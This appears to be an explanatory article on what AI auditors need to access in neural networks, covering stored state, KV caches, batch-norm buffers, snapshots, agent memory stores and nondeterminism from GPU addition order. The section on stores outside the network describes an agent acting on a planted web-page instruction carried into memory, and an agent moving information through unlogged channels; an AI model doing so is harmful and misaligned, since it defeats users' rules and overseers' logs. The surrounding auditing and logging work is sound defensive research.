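# Which model properties and internal states auditors of neural networks need to access

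## What a network stores while it runs, and what an auditor may do with it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, before anyone uses the network. Many networks also store other numbers while they run, and these can change the answer to the next input. A safety auditor needs to find out what such a network stores, and may need permission to read, replace or erase the stored values.

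That person is usually carrying out part of an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model, and the methods behind it, meet stated requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures what a system does, and proposes audits that include both. For example, an auditor would verify a developer's statement that its service keeps nothing between requests, and evaluate how readily the model helps with a cyberattack. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that outsiders do more,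 because a company that decides when its own product is safe enough to release has a conflict of interest. Developers and outsiders both examine the target model, meaning the network together with the software that runs it.

### Two equations for a running network

Two equations describe any target model one step at a time:

next state = F(weights, state, input, random draw)

output = G(weights, state, input, random draw)

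The input is what arrives at this step, such as one word, one image or one whole request. The random draw is what the program takes from a random number generator, for instance to choose among several likely next words. The state is everything the target model stored after earlier inputs that can still affect its response to a later input. F and G are the arithmetic.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, 0.5, and a single stored number, which starts at 0. At each step, the network multiplies the stored number by the weight, adds the input, then outputs the sum and stores it as the new number. Given the input 1 three times, it returns 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If the stored number is reset to 0 and the inputs are repeated, the network returns the same three outputs in the same order. An auditor who didn't know about the stored number might attribute the differences between the outputs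 to chance.

A target model is stateful if two different stored states can lead it to different outputs for the same input and the same random draw. It is deterministic if the same input, state, settings and random seed always give the same output. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes every draw. The toy network is both stateful and deterministic, and so is a chatbot that picks its words at random, provided that the same seed reproduces the same picks. A model is not deterministic if anything besides the input, state, settings and seed can change its output, such as other customers' requests on the same server.

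Under greedy decoding, a language model always takes the top-scoring next word, so the random draw drops out of both equations. Pakniyat (2026), in a paper that applies control theory to language models, proves that a model writing on by itself in this way, with a limited text window and a fixed rule for ties, must end up in a loop. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so one must eventually recur, and everything after it repeats.

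Recurrence is a narrower idea than statefulness. A network is recurrent if it feeds a stored result of its own computation back into a later step. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes one layer of a recurrent network as a function that takes the current word and the stored vector from the previous step, and returns an updated word and a new vector. A system can be stateful without being recurrent. If the surrounding software counts a user's visits and adds the count to each request, the answers may depend on the past even though the network feeds none of its own results back into itself. A recurrent network can also be stateless from one sentence to the next, if its operator clears the stored vector after each full stop, though it still carries information between words within a sentence. Anyone who calls a model "stateless" therefore needs to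 specify what counts as one input.

### Where the real objects go

Weights fill the first place in the brackets and normally stay fixed during use. Buffers, which are arrays stored in the network that aren't trained weights, are harder to classify. The usual example, also given in *Buffer*, a reference page for the neural network library PyTorch, is the running mean in batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network by their average and spread, keeping running averages during training and applying them afterwards. These averages act like extra weights if the software freezes them after training, but some systems keep updating them as new data arrive, which makes them state. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), a survey mainly about training, counts them as explicit, resettable state. Layer normalization, which transformers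 commonly use instead, treats each example separately and keeps no running averages.

PyTorch also lets a programmer leave a buffer out of the saved copy of a network. An auditor who receives only the saved file may then lack an array that the running system has.

An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes an input. Most activations are discarded when the step ends, and they don't appear in either equation because they are intermediate results in computing F and G. An activation becomes state only if the program stores it for a later step.

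The term "hidden state" has two meanings. In a recurrent network, it is the vector that passes from one step to the next, which makes it state in the full sense. In writing on transformers, the design behind most large language models, it usually means the output of one complete transformer block for one token (a word or piece of a word), as *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines it. That output passes to the next block within the same pass and need not be kept afterwards. An auditor who asks a developer for "the hidden states" could therefore receive either.

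Some state is stored outside the network. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads instructions from a text file called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, edits to that file do not apply mid-session. Both the file and the copy that the running session has loaded count as state of the target model. If an auditor empties the file mid-session, the loaded copy remains.

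### When a transformer carries something over

In each layer, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions.

Suppose a chat program sends the complete conversation with every request, and the server discards its intermediate results after each answer. The model can still answer a question about something the user mentioned ten minutes ago, because the earlier message is in the input again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also sends the full conversation in a new request for each message, and without caching the server would process the full history every time.

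The model writes an answer one token at a time. Recomputing the whole text for each new token would be wasteful, so within a single answer the software stores the keys and values of the earlier tokens in the KV cache. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head stores a key and a value of 64 numbers each, so the cache grows by 18,432 numbers per token. For the larger LLaMA-2-7B, Oren and colleagues put the cache at 0.28 gigabytes for 512 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096.

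The cache plays exactly the role of the state in the equations. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) gives a single function that takes the previous cache and the current token and returns the new cache and an output. Pakniyat gives one equation for the next cache and another for the scores of the possible next tokens, and proves that these scores equal the ones the model would compute by reprocessing the full text. The proof relies on the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask gives every later token an attention weight of zero, and all the other operations in a layer treat each token separately. Adding a token therefore doesn't change the numbers for earlier tokens in the first layer, and therefore in every later layer, so the stored keys and values remain correct.

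So an auditor who has the full text could in principle delete the cache and rebuild it. But the proof that this works assumes exact arithmetic, and real chips round. Some software also trims the cache to save memory, which makes the model different from the one with the full cache. Oren and colleagues discarded the entries that received the least attention and kept an eighth of the full size. On a test with whole books, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed close to the original, within 0.4 points.

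Oren and colleagues argue that although transformers were designed to process sequences non-recurrently, a transformer generating text amounts to a recurrent network whose state gains a row with every token. That seems right from one token to the next, but whether the state carries over between requests depends on the server.

Servers now often keep the cache after the answer is complete. OpenAI stores keys and values for the start of a prompt, if it is long enough (at least 1,024 tokens on recent models), and reuses them when a later request begins identically. On those models customers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and the company may keep entries for longer. The entries are stored on individual machines, so whether a request can reuse one depends partly on which machine handles it. Under Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, entries last either five minutes, renewed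 at each use, or an hour. The open-source server software vLLM labels each block of the cache with a code computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before them, and looks for a match when a new request comes in.

vLLM's developers write in *Automatic Prefix Caching* that reuse "won't change model outputs". If so, the retained cache affects only speed and price. Outsiders can still measure speed, and *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports that response-time tests at 17 providers revealed caching at 8. At 7, one customer's request could speed up another's. There is weaker evidence that caching can also change the output. In the forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a vLLM user described a response that repeated itself endlessly, and said that other requests with the same opening then did the same until the opening was slightly edited. The user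 suspected the cache, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

### What an auditor may do

"Access" to a network covers several permissions, and a developer can grant one without the others. The toy network, which stores the value 1.5, shows what each permission adds.

| Permission | What the auditor does | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Know a property | Learns a fact from documents or staff | Learns that it stores one number |
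| Read | Sees an internal value | Sees 1.5 |
| Set | Replaces a value and lets the network run on | Puts in 10, after which the input 1 gives 6 |
| Clear | Returns the state to its starting value | Puts it back to 0 |
| Save and restore | Copies the full state (a snapshot) and resumes from the copy | Tries input 1, goes back to 1.5, tries input 2, and gets 1.75 and 2.75 |
| Take gradients | Computes how fast an output changes as an input, activation or weight changes | Finds that the output rises by 1.5 per unit of the weight |
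| Change weights | Edits the weights or trains the network further | Makes the weight 0, so that the past has no effect |

An auditor with read access can see that a stored value correlates with a behaviour, but needs set access to test whether the value causes it. Clearing stored values requires neither kind of access, since restarting the program may be enough. An auditor can also restore a snapshot without being able to decipher it.

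An auditor can sometimes work out the state without read access. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if a language model's state is just the text in its context window, an observer of the output can reconstruct the whole state once the model has written enough to fill the window. An observer who knows the starting text can do this from the first step. Hidden system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text, can defeat the method because different prompts may lead to outputs that the observer cannot tell apart.

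People tend to leave out permissions that concern stored state. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what researchers do with a model into sampling from it, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and learning about its background. Its detailed list includes weights, activations and gradients, but not clearing a cache or restoring a saved one. Running the software oneself does not guarantee this access. vLLM has no public interface for reading or altering cache blocks, according to an answer in the forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*. Its operator can switch off reuse between requests, so that each cache serves only one request, as a reply in *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching* confirms. Similarly, OpenAI lets customers of its recent models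 stop a request from using the prompt cache or adding to it, but this setting does not clear what is already stored.

### The four access labels

Most writing on audits uses coarser terms, which Casper and colleagues borrowed from software testing and extended. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests, and it can accompany any of the others. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. Sources disagree on whether black-box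 access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit, while Casper and colleagues hold that rigorous audits need more.

Papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access, whether full or de facto. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access. It also classes as black-box much that an ordinary customer never gets, including versions of the model without safety training and copies from partway through training. Readers of an audit report that gives only the label therefore can't tell whether the auditors could fine-tune the model or test these other versions.

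The access labels barely cover stored state or determinism. Charnock and colleagues list methods for each level, but none of them clears what the system has stored or repeats a run under the same seed. The closest is permission to change the sampling algorithm, which could let an auditor switch to greedy decoding and remove the random draw. Their white-box entry mentions viewing and changing "internal states", but uses the phrase to describe activations, gradients and logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. A tester with black-box access to a chatbot may have a button that starts a fresh session and deletes the saved memories, while a tester who has every weight of the same network may be unable to empty the cache on the company's server.

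## Listing everything the network carries from one input to the next

To empty or copy a system's state, an auditor first needs a list of what the state contains. Each entry should record where the item is stored, how long it lasts, what writes it, and whether the auditor can read, set, clear and save it. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis sort the memory of a training run similarly, by source, lifetime and visibility. Visibility includes whether anyone can reset the item, and whether a log or checksum lets others verify what the system carried over. A checksum is a short code computed from an array, and it almost always changes if the array does, so an auditor can use checksums to confirm that a buffer stayed the same between two tests without reading it.

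The list below is for a hypothetical assistant that handles text and images, updates its weights during use and keeps notes on its users. Few real systems would need every row.

| Item | Where it is | How long it lasts | What writes it | Read, set, clear, save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running mean and variance | Buffers in the network | Fades with each new batch | Batches processed in training mode | All four, for anyone running the program |
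| Hidden vector of a recurrent part | Memory of the running program | Until the program clears it | Every step | All four, but the weights file usually lacks it |
| KV cache | Memory of the server | One answer, or up to hours | Every token | Often the operator only |
| Position of the random number generator | Running program | Until someone reseeds it | Every random draw | All four, unless a company's interface hides it |
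| Training or evaluation mode | Setting inside the network | Until someone switches it | The operator's code | Read and set; the weights file lacks it |
| Weights changed during use | Network, adapter or memory module | Until a later update or a restore | The update rule | Save before the first update |
| Notes, permissions, unfinished tasks | Database outside the network | Weeks or longer | Model, user or software | Often only partly, through a settings page |
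| Files, browser sessions | The environment the assistant acts on | Until something changes them | The assistant's actions | Copy or reset a test environment; sent messages stay sent |

An auditor can use the developer's documents and source code to draft a list of the state a network carries from one input to the next. The draft will probably have gaps, partly because people look for state only in the parts of a network they expect to have memory.

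### An average that carries earlier batches forward

Some networks that engineers would not call recurrent keep state in their own buffers. An ordinary image classifier passes each picture once from the first layer to the last, and no layer receives an output from an earlier picture. If it uses batch normalization, however, it stores a running mean and a running variance for each feature. PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d*, the reference page for one such layer, gives the update rule:

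new running mean = (1 − momentum) × old running mean + momentum × mean of the new batch

The default momentum is 0.1. If the running mean starts at 0 and the first batch has a mean of 10, the new running mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. After a second batch with a mean of 10, it is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

The stored values affect the output in evaluation mode, when the layer subtracts the running mean from its input and divides by the square root of the running variance (plus a tiny constant). If the variance stays at 1 and the layer's learned scale and shift do nothing, an input of 10 gives 10 before the two batches, 9.0 after one and 8.1 after both, even though the weights are the same each time. An old batch's influence shrinks by a tenth with every later batch, so it falls below half its original size after seven batches and below a tenth after 22.

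In training mode, a batch normalization layer normalizes with the current batch's mean and variance and also updates its running averages. In evaluation mode, it normalizes with the running averages without updating them. Some developers deliberately keep updating the averages during use to adapt to new kinds of data, but this can also happen by accident. PyTorch starts every network in training mode, and its tutorial on saving models warns that forgetting to switch to evaluation mode will "yield inconsistent inference results". While the network stays in training mode, the running averages drift, but the drift affects the outputs only after someone switches the network to evaluation mode.

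The meaning of "momentum" also varies, so an entry on the list should give the formula and not just the setting. In RunningMean, a small module defined in the PyTorch notes on modules, a momentum of 0.9 is the weight on the *old* value, but in the batch normalization layer it would be the weight on the *new* value. With that weighting, the running mean in the example above would jump to 9.0 and then 9.9.

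The averaging rule is technically recurrent, since each new mean depends on the previous one. But developers who call a classifier non-recurrent are usually thinking only of its layers. An auditor will therefore learn more by asking what the system stores than whether it is recurrent.

### What the saved file leaves out

PyTorch programmers normally save a network as a "state dictionary", a named collection of its weights and buffers. The dictionary leaves out buffers marked as non-persistent. The PyTorch notes demonstrate this with a module whose second buffer holds five random numbers and is non-persistent. The code saves the module and loads the file into a fresh copy, which keeps the five random numbers generated when it was created. Loading raises no error, even though the copy's second buffer differs from the original's.

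An auditor with the running program can find this kind of gap by comparing the buffers that the program reports with the names in the saved file. Any buffer missing from the file is non-persistent. The comparison misses plain arrays that a programmer attaches to the network without registering them, because, according to PyTorch, these are not added to the list of buffers. Someone has to read the code to find them. The tutorial on saving models could mislead readers, because it says that saving the learned parameters is enough for later use. Running averages are not learned parameters, although the tutorial's recommended method, saving the state dictionary, does include them.

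Other gaps concern things that stay fixed but that the network depends on. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, audited networks that approximate a standard calculation for electricity grids, which finds how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost within physical limits. They re-encoded the same grid in 13 ways, for instance by renumbering its junctions, and checked whether the predictions stayed the same once translated back. All 17 set-ups they tested failed on at least six of the 13 re-encodings.

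Peng and Nair explain that an auditor with source code and a training recipe can test an architecture with random weights. To test what a network has learned, the auditor also needs the trained weights, the exact preprocessing, the normalization statistics, the order of the input columns, and a working path from a case file to final outputs. For example, if the training software subtracted 50 from each reading and divided by 10, the network learned to treat a reading of 60 as 1. An auditor who has the weights but not those two numbers might feed it 60 instead of 1. Only two published models of the type they wanted to study came with both compatible weights and a working path.

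Much of the trouble came from the preprocessing. In one case, renumbering the junctions of a grid changed the predictions of a model called GridSFM-Open by 30.48 on the researchers' discrepancy scale. The researchers then replaced the arrays computed before the prediction network with correctly matched ones, one group at a time. The score was still 30.47 after the first replacements, but about 0.00005 after the last. Nearly all of the error in that case therefore entered before the prediction network, though other re-encodings left substantial errors after the same replacements.

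A separate model took in coordinates computed from eigenvectors of the grid's graph. The signs of these eigenvectors are arbitrary. The software had computed the coordinates on a GPU for training, and the audit computed them on a CPU. With the same weights, this change alone raised the average error from the developer's 0.0125 to 0.0885, a sevenfold increase that an auditor who didn't know about the change could easily have blamed on the network. Preprocessing code and library versions belong in an appendix to the list, because they don't change between inputs and so aren't state.

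### One input after two histories

A simple test shows whether anything carries over at all. The auditor gives the same input after two different histories and compares the outputs:

1. Start the system in a fresh process, with a fixed random seed, and give it history A, such as 20 questions about cooking.
2. Give it the probe, an input chosen in advance, and record the output. If possible, record the logits too, because two different sets of scores can produce the same top word.
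3. Start again from the same point with history B, such as 20 questions about chemistry. Before the probe, put the random number generator at the position it had in step 2.
4. Repeat the run with history A several times, to see how much the output varies when nothing has changed.
5. If the outputs after A and B differ by more than the repeats of A do, something has carried over.
6. Run A and B again, but set every item on the list to the same value just before the probe. If a difference remains, the list is incomplete.

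The toy network from the previous section halves its stored number, adds the input and stores the result. After the inputs 1 and 1, it stores 1.5, and a probe of 1 returns 1.75. After the single input 5, the same probe returns 3.5. If the auditor clears the stored number before the probe, both runs return 1.

Step 6 is based on a requirement that Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *Transfiver*, call history sufficiency. Transfiver is a design for assistants whose users can see and edit everything the system has stored about them. If two histories leave such a system in the same declared state, it should respond the same way to any later input after either history. If its responses differ, it must be storing some information outside the declared state.

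A negative result is weak evidence, however. One batch with a mean of 19 leaves the running mean of the earlier example at 1.9, as do two batches with a mean of 10. An auditor who picked those two histories would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the layer stores nothing. Auditors can strengthen the test by using many pairs of histories and by adding a positive control, in which they deliberately switch on a running average and check that the test detects it.

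The probe can also come too early to detect a retained value. Park and colleagues took 44 items from recorded conversations in which a user stated a value and later replaced it. They tried to remove the old value either by leaving it out of the text assembled for the current turn or by marking it as retracted in the store. On that turn the language model received identical lines either way, so its answers were identical, and a test that stopped there would have rated the two methods as equal. On the next turn, the omitted value came back in 31 of the 44 items and the retracted one in none. Accuracy on the current value was then 43% to 52% with omission, depending on the model, and 66% to 70% with retraction.

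Testers who can only chat with a system can branch the conversation instead. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) had language models host the game, in which the host silently picks a word and the player guesses letters. Partway through, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted all the clues so far. A host that had stored a word should confirm that word and reject the rest.

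Standard chat models failed at every size tested. They may pick a word in their private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning between turns, according to the January 2026 paper. The paper also includes a proof that an agent that has only the public conversation can't both keep a secret and answer consistently. If two words fit the clues, some guess requires a different reply for each word, but the agent has the same information in both cases.

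That argument assumes the word could have been either of the two. A model that always picked "piano" would pass the test without storing anything. If a model passes, the auditor should therefore start many games with the same opening and check that the word varies.

### Saving, restoring and continuing

A stricter test asks whether the listed items are enough to resume a run exactly. Park and colleagues call the property "nothing persistent outside S", where S is the declared state. It holds if S, and the saved file, include "every interaction-specific persistent variable that can affect the distribution of future outputs". Activations and fresh random draws may stay out, since they don't outlast the step. The test goes as follows:

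1. Run the system up to a chosen point and save every listed item to disk.
2. Let the original run continue on fixed inputs, and record its logits and its state after each step.
3. Start a fresh process, load the weights and the saved file, and give it the same inputs with the same random draws.
4. Compare the logits and the states step by step, for long enough that a rarely used item would come into play.
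5. Repeat the restore with a deliberately wrong value for one item at a time, and check that the run changes.

The fresh process matters because an item missing from the file could survive in the old process's memory and make the file look complete. Step 5 guards against the program never reading the saved file, in which case the restored run may match regardless of what the file contains.

Park and colleagues tested their own system and found that the view shown to the user was the same after saving and reloading for all 44 items. This test is less strict than comparing logits. The saved file also omits each entry's provenance, importance and usage count, so the result covers only the fields that the system currently uses to choose entries.

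Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, ran a much fuller version on world models, which are networks that generate video of a scene as a user or program moves through it. One of them, Cosmos3-Nano, generates each stretch of video from a single earlier frame plus random draws. Lin saved that frame and the state of the random number generator, steered the model elsewhere, restored both and let it continue. Lin then compared this run with one that had never been steered away, using DINOv2, an image-recognition network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were for the two runs.

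| What Lin restored | Similarity to the run that never left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.941 |
| Random number generator only | 0.935 |
| Frame only | 0.983 |
| Both | 1.000 |

With both items restored, the pixels were identical too. The first row shows that two videos from the same model look much alike even with nothing restored, so the useful part of the scale starts at around 0.94, and the score should not be read as a percentage of correct pixels. Restoring the frame accounted for most of the recovery. Restoring the generator alone did not help, but the match was not exact without it. Exact equality is the better criterion when it is possible, because an auditor who accepted any score above 0.98 would have passed a snapshot with an item missing.

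Lin also ran the wrong-value control, keeping the frame intact but replacing the generator's state with a wrong one. Similarity fell to 0.979, and to 0.970 in a second model, WorldMem. In a third, Matrix-Game 2.0, only 3% of the output values still matched. For the fresh-process test, one process ran without interruption, another saved its state to disk partway through and ended, and a third loaded the file and finished the run. On all three models, the third process's output was identical to that of the uninterrupted run.

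The same paper gives a procedure for finding out which of the listed items a snapshot needs. The auditor leaves out one item at a time, marks it as necessary if the continuation changes, and then restores only the necessary items. If that isn't enough to reproduce the original continuation, the auditor adds back whichever item improves the match most, and repeats this until it is. The last step is needed because some items can replace each other. If the program can rebuild X from Y and Y from X, the continuation changes only when both are left out, so testing them one at a time marks neither as necessary.

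The three models differed in how much state they needed and whether it grew during a run. Cosmos3 needed 1.38 megabytes, however long the run. WorldMem needed a bank of stored frames that took up 185 kilobytes and grew by about 37 kilobytes per frame. Matrix-Game 2.0 needed about 1.67 gigabytes, mostly keys and values, with a fixed upper limit. Lin's software also held the last frame of every session for scoring. That frame is part of the state in Cosmos3, because the restored run starts from it, but not in WorldMem, where the restore never reads it. Counting it would have put WorldMem's state at 2.95 megabytes.

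Lin concludes more broadly that world models appear to forget scenes in benchmarks because server software discards the state, not because of a fault in the models. I'm cautious only about how far the restore goes, because it takes the program back to the moment before the excursion.

The saved items are therefore enough to replay a run, but the model might still draw the room differently if the camera turned away and back within one continuous video. The exact matches came from a single GPU that handled one session at a time, and a busy commercial server may not reproduce them.

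### Weights that change during use

Some systems keep updating their weights, an adapter (a small set of added weights) or a separate memory module after release. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a log entry such as "weights, updated 50 times" is not enough. Suppose a weight starts at 1, update A adds 1 and update B doubles. A followed by B gives 4, while B followed by A gives 3. The paper proves that the number of updates of each type determines the final state from every starting point only if swapping any two types never changes the result. Even then, an answer given partway through depends on which updates came before it. The log therefore needs to record, in order, the updates that preceded each answer.

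Which layers are updated most often also matters. Zhao and colleagues divided the 24 layers of a model with about 760 million parameters into four bands. They updated one band at every opportunity, another at every second, another at every fourth and the last at every eighth. There are 24 ways to assign these rates to the bands, all with the same nominal number of updates. On 6,000 examples of finding one item hidden in a text, accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% depending on the assignment. The ranking applies to one model and one task, but the spread is large for systems that cannot be told apart by update count alone.

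Short test prompts can hide such differences. All 24 schedules are equivalent on a prompt too short for a single update, and they don't all differ from one another until there have been four update opportunities. On one question-answering test, swapping the two slowest rates changed the update history for only one of 1,954 questions and didn't change accuracy.

The update mechanism may store information of its own, such as a running average of past gradients, and a snapshot has to include it. Writing the old fact back in to undo an update is probably not a safe substitute for a snapshot. In six selected settings, a method that trains adapters learned every new fact, but none of the six met the study's requirements for later recall or for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. ROME, which edits facts directly in the weights, retained its edits in all 13 settings tested but failed the check on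 unrelated answers in every one.

Zhao and colleagues tested their logging method on a small model by deliberately corrupting 16 records, and it rejected all of them. They state that the method relies on a rule, fixed in advance, about which updates can affect an answer. The method can't find unknown routes by itself, so auditors still need the two-histories test.

### Stores outside the network

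Agents, which are language models that act through software tools, often keep most of their lasting state outside the network. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) include in this state saved memories, lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, passwords and access tokens, and the conditions that make an agent act unprompted. For each item, they ask what allows it to influence an action, who may use it, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether the system can undo its effects, and whether it serves as evidence or as an instruction. They found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving this state, with less on governing, recovering or deleting it. An auditor who lists only memories could easily miss an expired permission that still works.

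Items also move between stores and change as they move. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's state into four stores: the working context (the prompt and its KV cache), the session history, the persistent memory, and the environment of files, web pages and programs. The code around the model, called the harness, moves material between them in eight ways. It brings in observations, assembles the prompt, summarizes old turns, writes memories, merges memories, carries out actions, rolls back to an earlier point, and delegates work to other agents.

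Shah and Kathrotia describe how a failure can involve several of these. An agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction. The page is so long that the harness summarizes the conversation, and the summary omits a rule the user had set. Text from the page also enters the persistent memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves that text and does something prohibited. The harness then restores the files, but the server still holds a stale KV cache. A log of tool calls would contain the prohibited action but little of what led to it.

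The proposed remedy is to make a record at every transfer. Each record gives the time, the step, who acted, and any approval, including how often the agent has used that approval. It identifies the input and output, with labels for source and trust. It also lists the checks performed and, for a rollback, identifies the server cache that corresponds to the restored files and memories. Each record contains a code computed from the previous record, so that later tampering can be detected. The harness writes the records to a store that the agent can't alter.

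To test this, they produced 240 multi-step runs, half without faults and half with a planted fault. The planted faults were of six kinds, with 20 runs for each, and included lost user rules, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Fault-free runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lifecycle events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
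| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The checks that didn't use a model missed only cases where a summary reworded a user's rule and lost its meaning but kept the names and identifiers. Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the full record lowered the share of faulty steps correctly identified from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing approvals and cache identifiers instead lowered it to 65.0%, and removing the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text lowered it to 83.3%.

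Recording transfers takes little time or storage. The median time to write a record was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers, and 81.6 microseconds for summaries. Checks that call a model take longer. The records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand transfers.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the same two people chose the fields and planted the faults, and an ordinary log has no field that could show a reused approval. The drop in detection when fields are missing is more useful to an auditor deciding what to request. Shah and Kathrotia also assume that nobody has tampered with the harness, and they acknowledge that an agent could still move information through a channel the harness doesn't log. If a company's interface hides the cache, the record can only list the cache's contents as unknown.

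## Finding out whether the same input gives the same output

The two-histories test and the save-and-restore test both compare runs, so an auditor using them needs to know how much two runs differ when nothing relevant has changed. Developers sometimes answer that their model is deterministic, which would make the difference zero, but "deterministic" can mean any of four claims, and one may be true of a system when the others are false.

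| Claim | Meaning | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed, same result | The random draws repeat | Rounding errors in the logits, which can change the token that a draw selects |
| Batch invariance | Other requests on the server at that moment have no effect | A different seed, chip or software version |
| Same result on other hardware | Another type or number of chips gives the same numbers | A different seed, and often other requests |
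| No sampling | The model always takes the top-scoring token | Rounding errors, when two tokens nearly tie |

Developers usually express the last claim as "temperature 0". Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token. Dividing by 0 is undefined, so by convention temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

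On a server that handles several customers at once, a system needs both a working seed and batch invariance to count as deterministic in the sense used so far. At temperature 0, it doesn't need a seed but still needs batch invariance.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero produced 102 different sums when a program added them in 10,000 random orders.

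A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each logit. The graphics chip (GPU) often splits a long sum among its cores and then combines the partial sums. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the standard operations in most language models combine these partial sums in a fixed order, so the common explanation for varying results, that cores finish in an unpredictable order, is wrong for those models. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bit-for-bit identical.

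The order of additions changes with the number of other customers' requests the server is handling. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so batches grow with traffic. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, split their sums partly according to batch size. With one request, a kernel may spread a single sum over several cores to keep them busy. With 200 requests, it can give each core whole sums to compute. The GPU then adds the same numbers in a different grouping, so the rounding differs.

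The KV cache can have the same effect. Suppose a kernel adds up keys and values in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. The kernel uses five blocks if it processes the two groups separately (three for the first and two for the second), but four if it processes all 128 tokens together. The same request may therefore produce slightly different logits depending on whether part of its text is cached. The cache also stores the rounding errors, so they can affect later tokens.

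Usually these errors are too small to change the choice of token. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they did change it. At the 280th step of an answer, one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which left a competing token with the highest logit. This is the smallest possible change for a number of this size in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for language models. After such a flip, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers produced one at a time with answers produced while the system was handling other requests. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but almost none matched after the first difference.

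In some models, other requests can change the output for reasons besides rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. If a sub-network has limited capacity, tokens from other requests can fill it, and a token that would have gone there goes elsewhere. Fixing the order of addition does not prevent this.

### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

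The lab then rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition for a request no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Because the lab changed only the kernels, this is strong evidence that the batch-dependent order had caused the variation, at least for that model and set-up.

The fix slowed the server down. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard vLLM software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% from deterministic inference in SGLang, a rival to vLLM.

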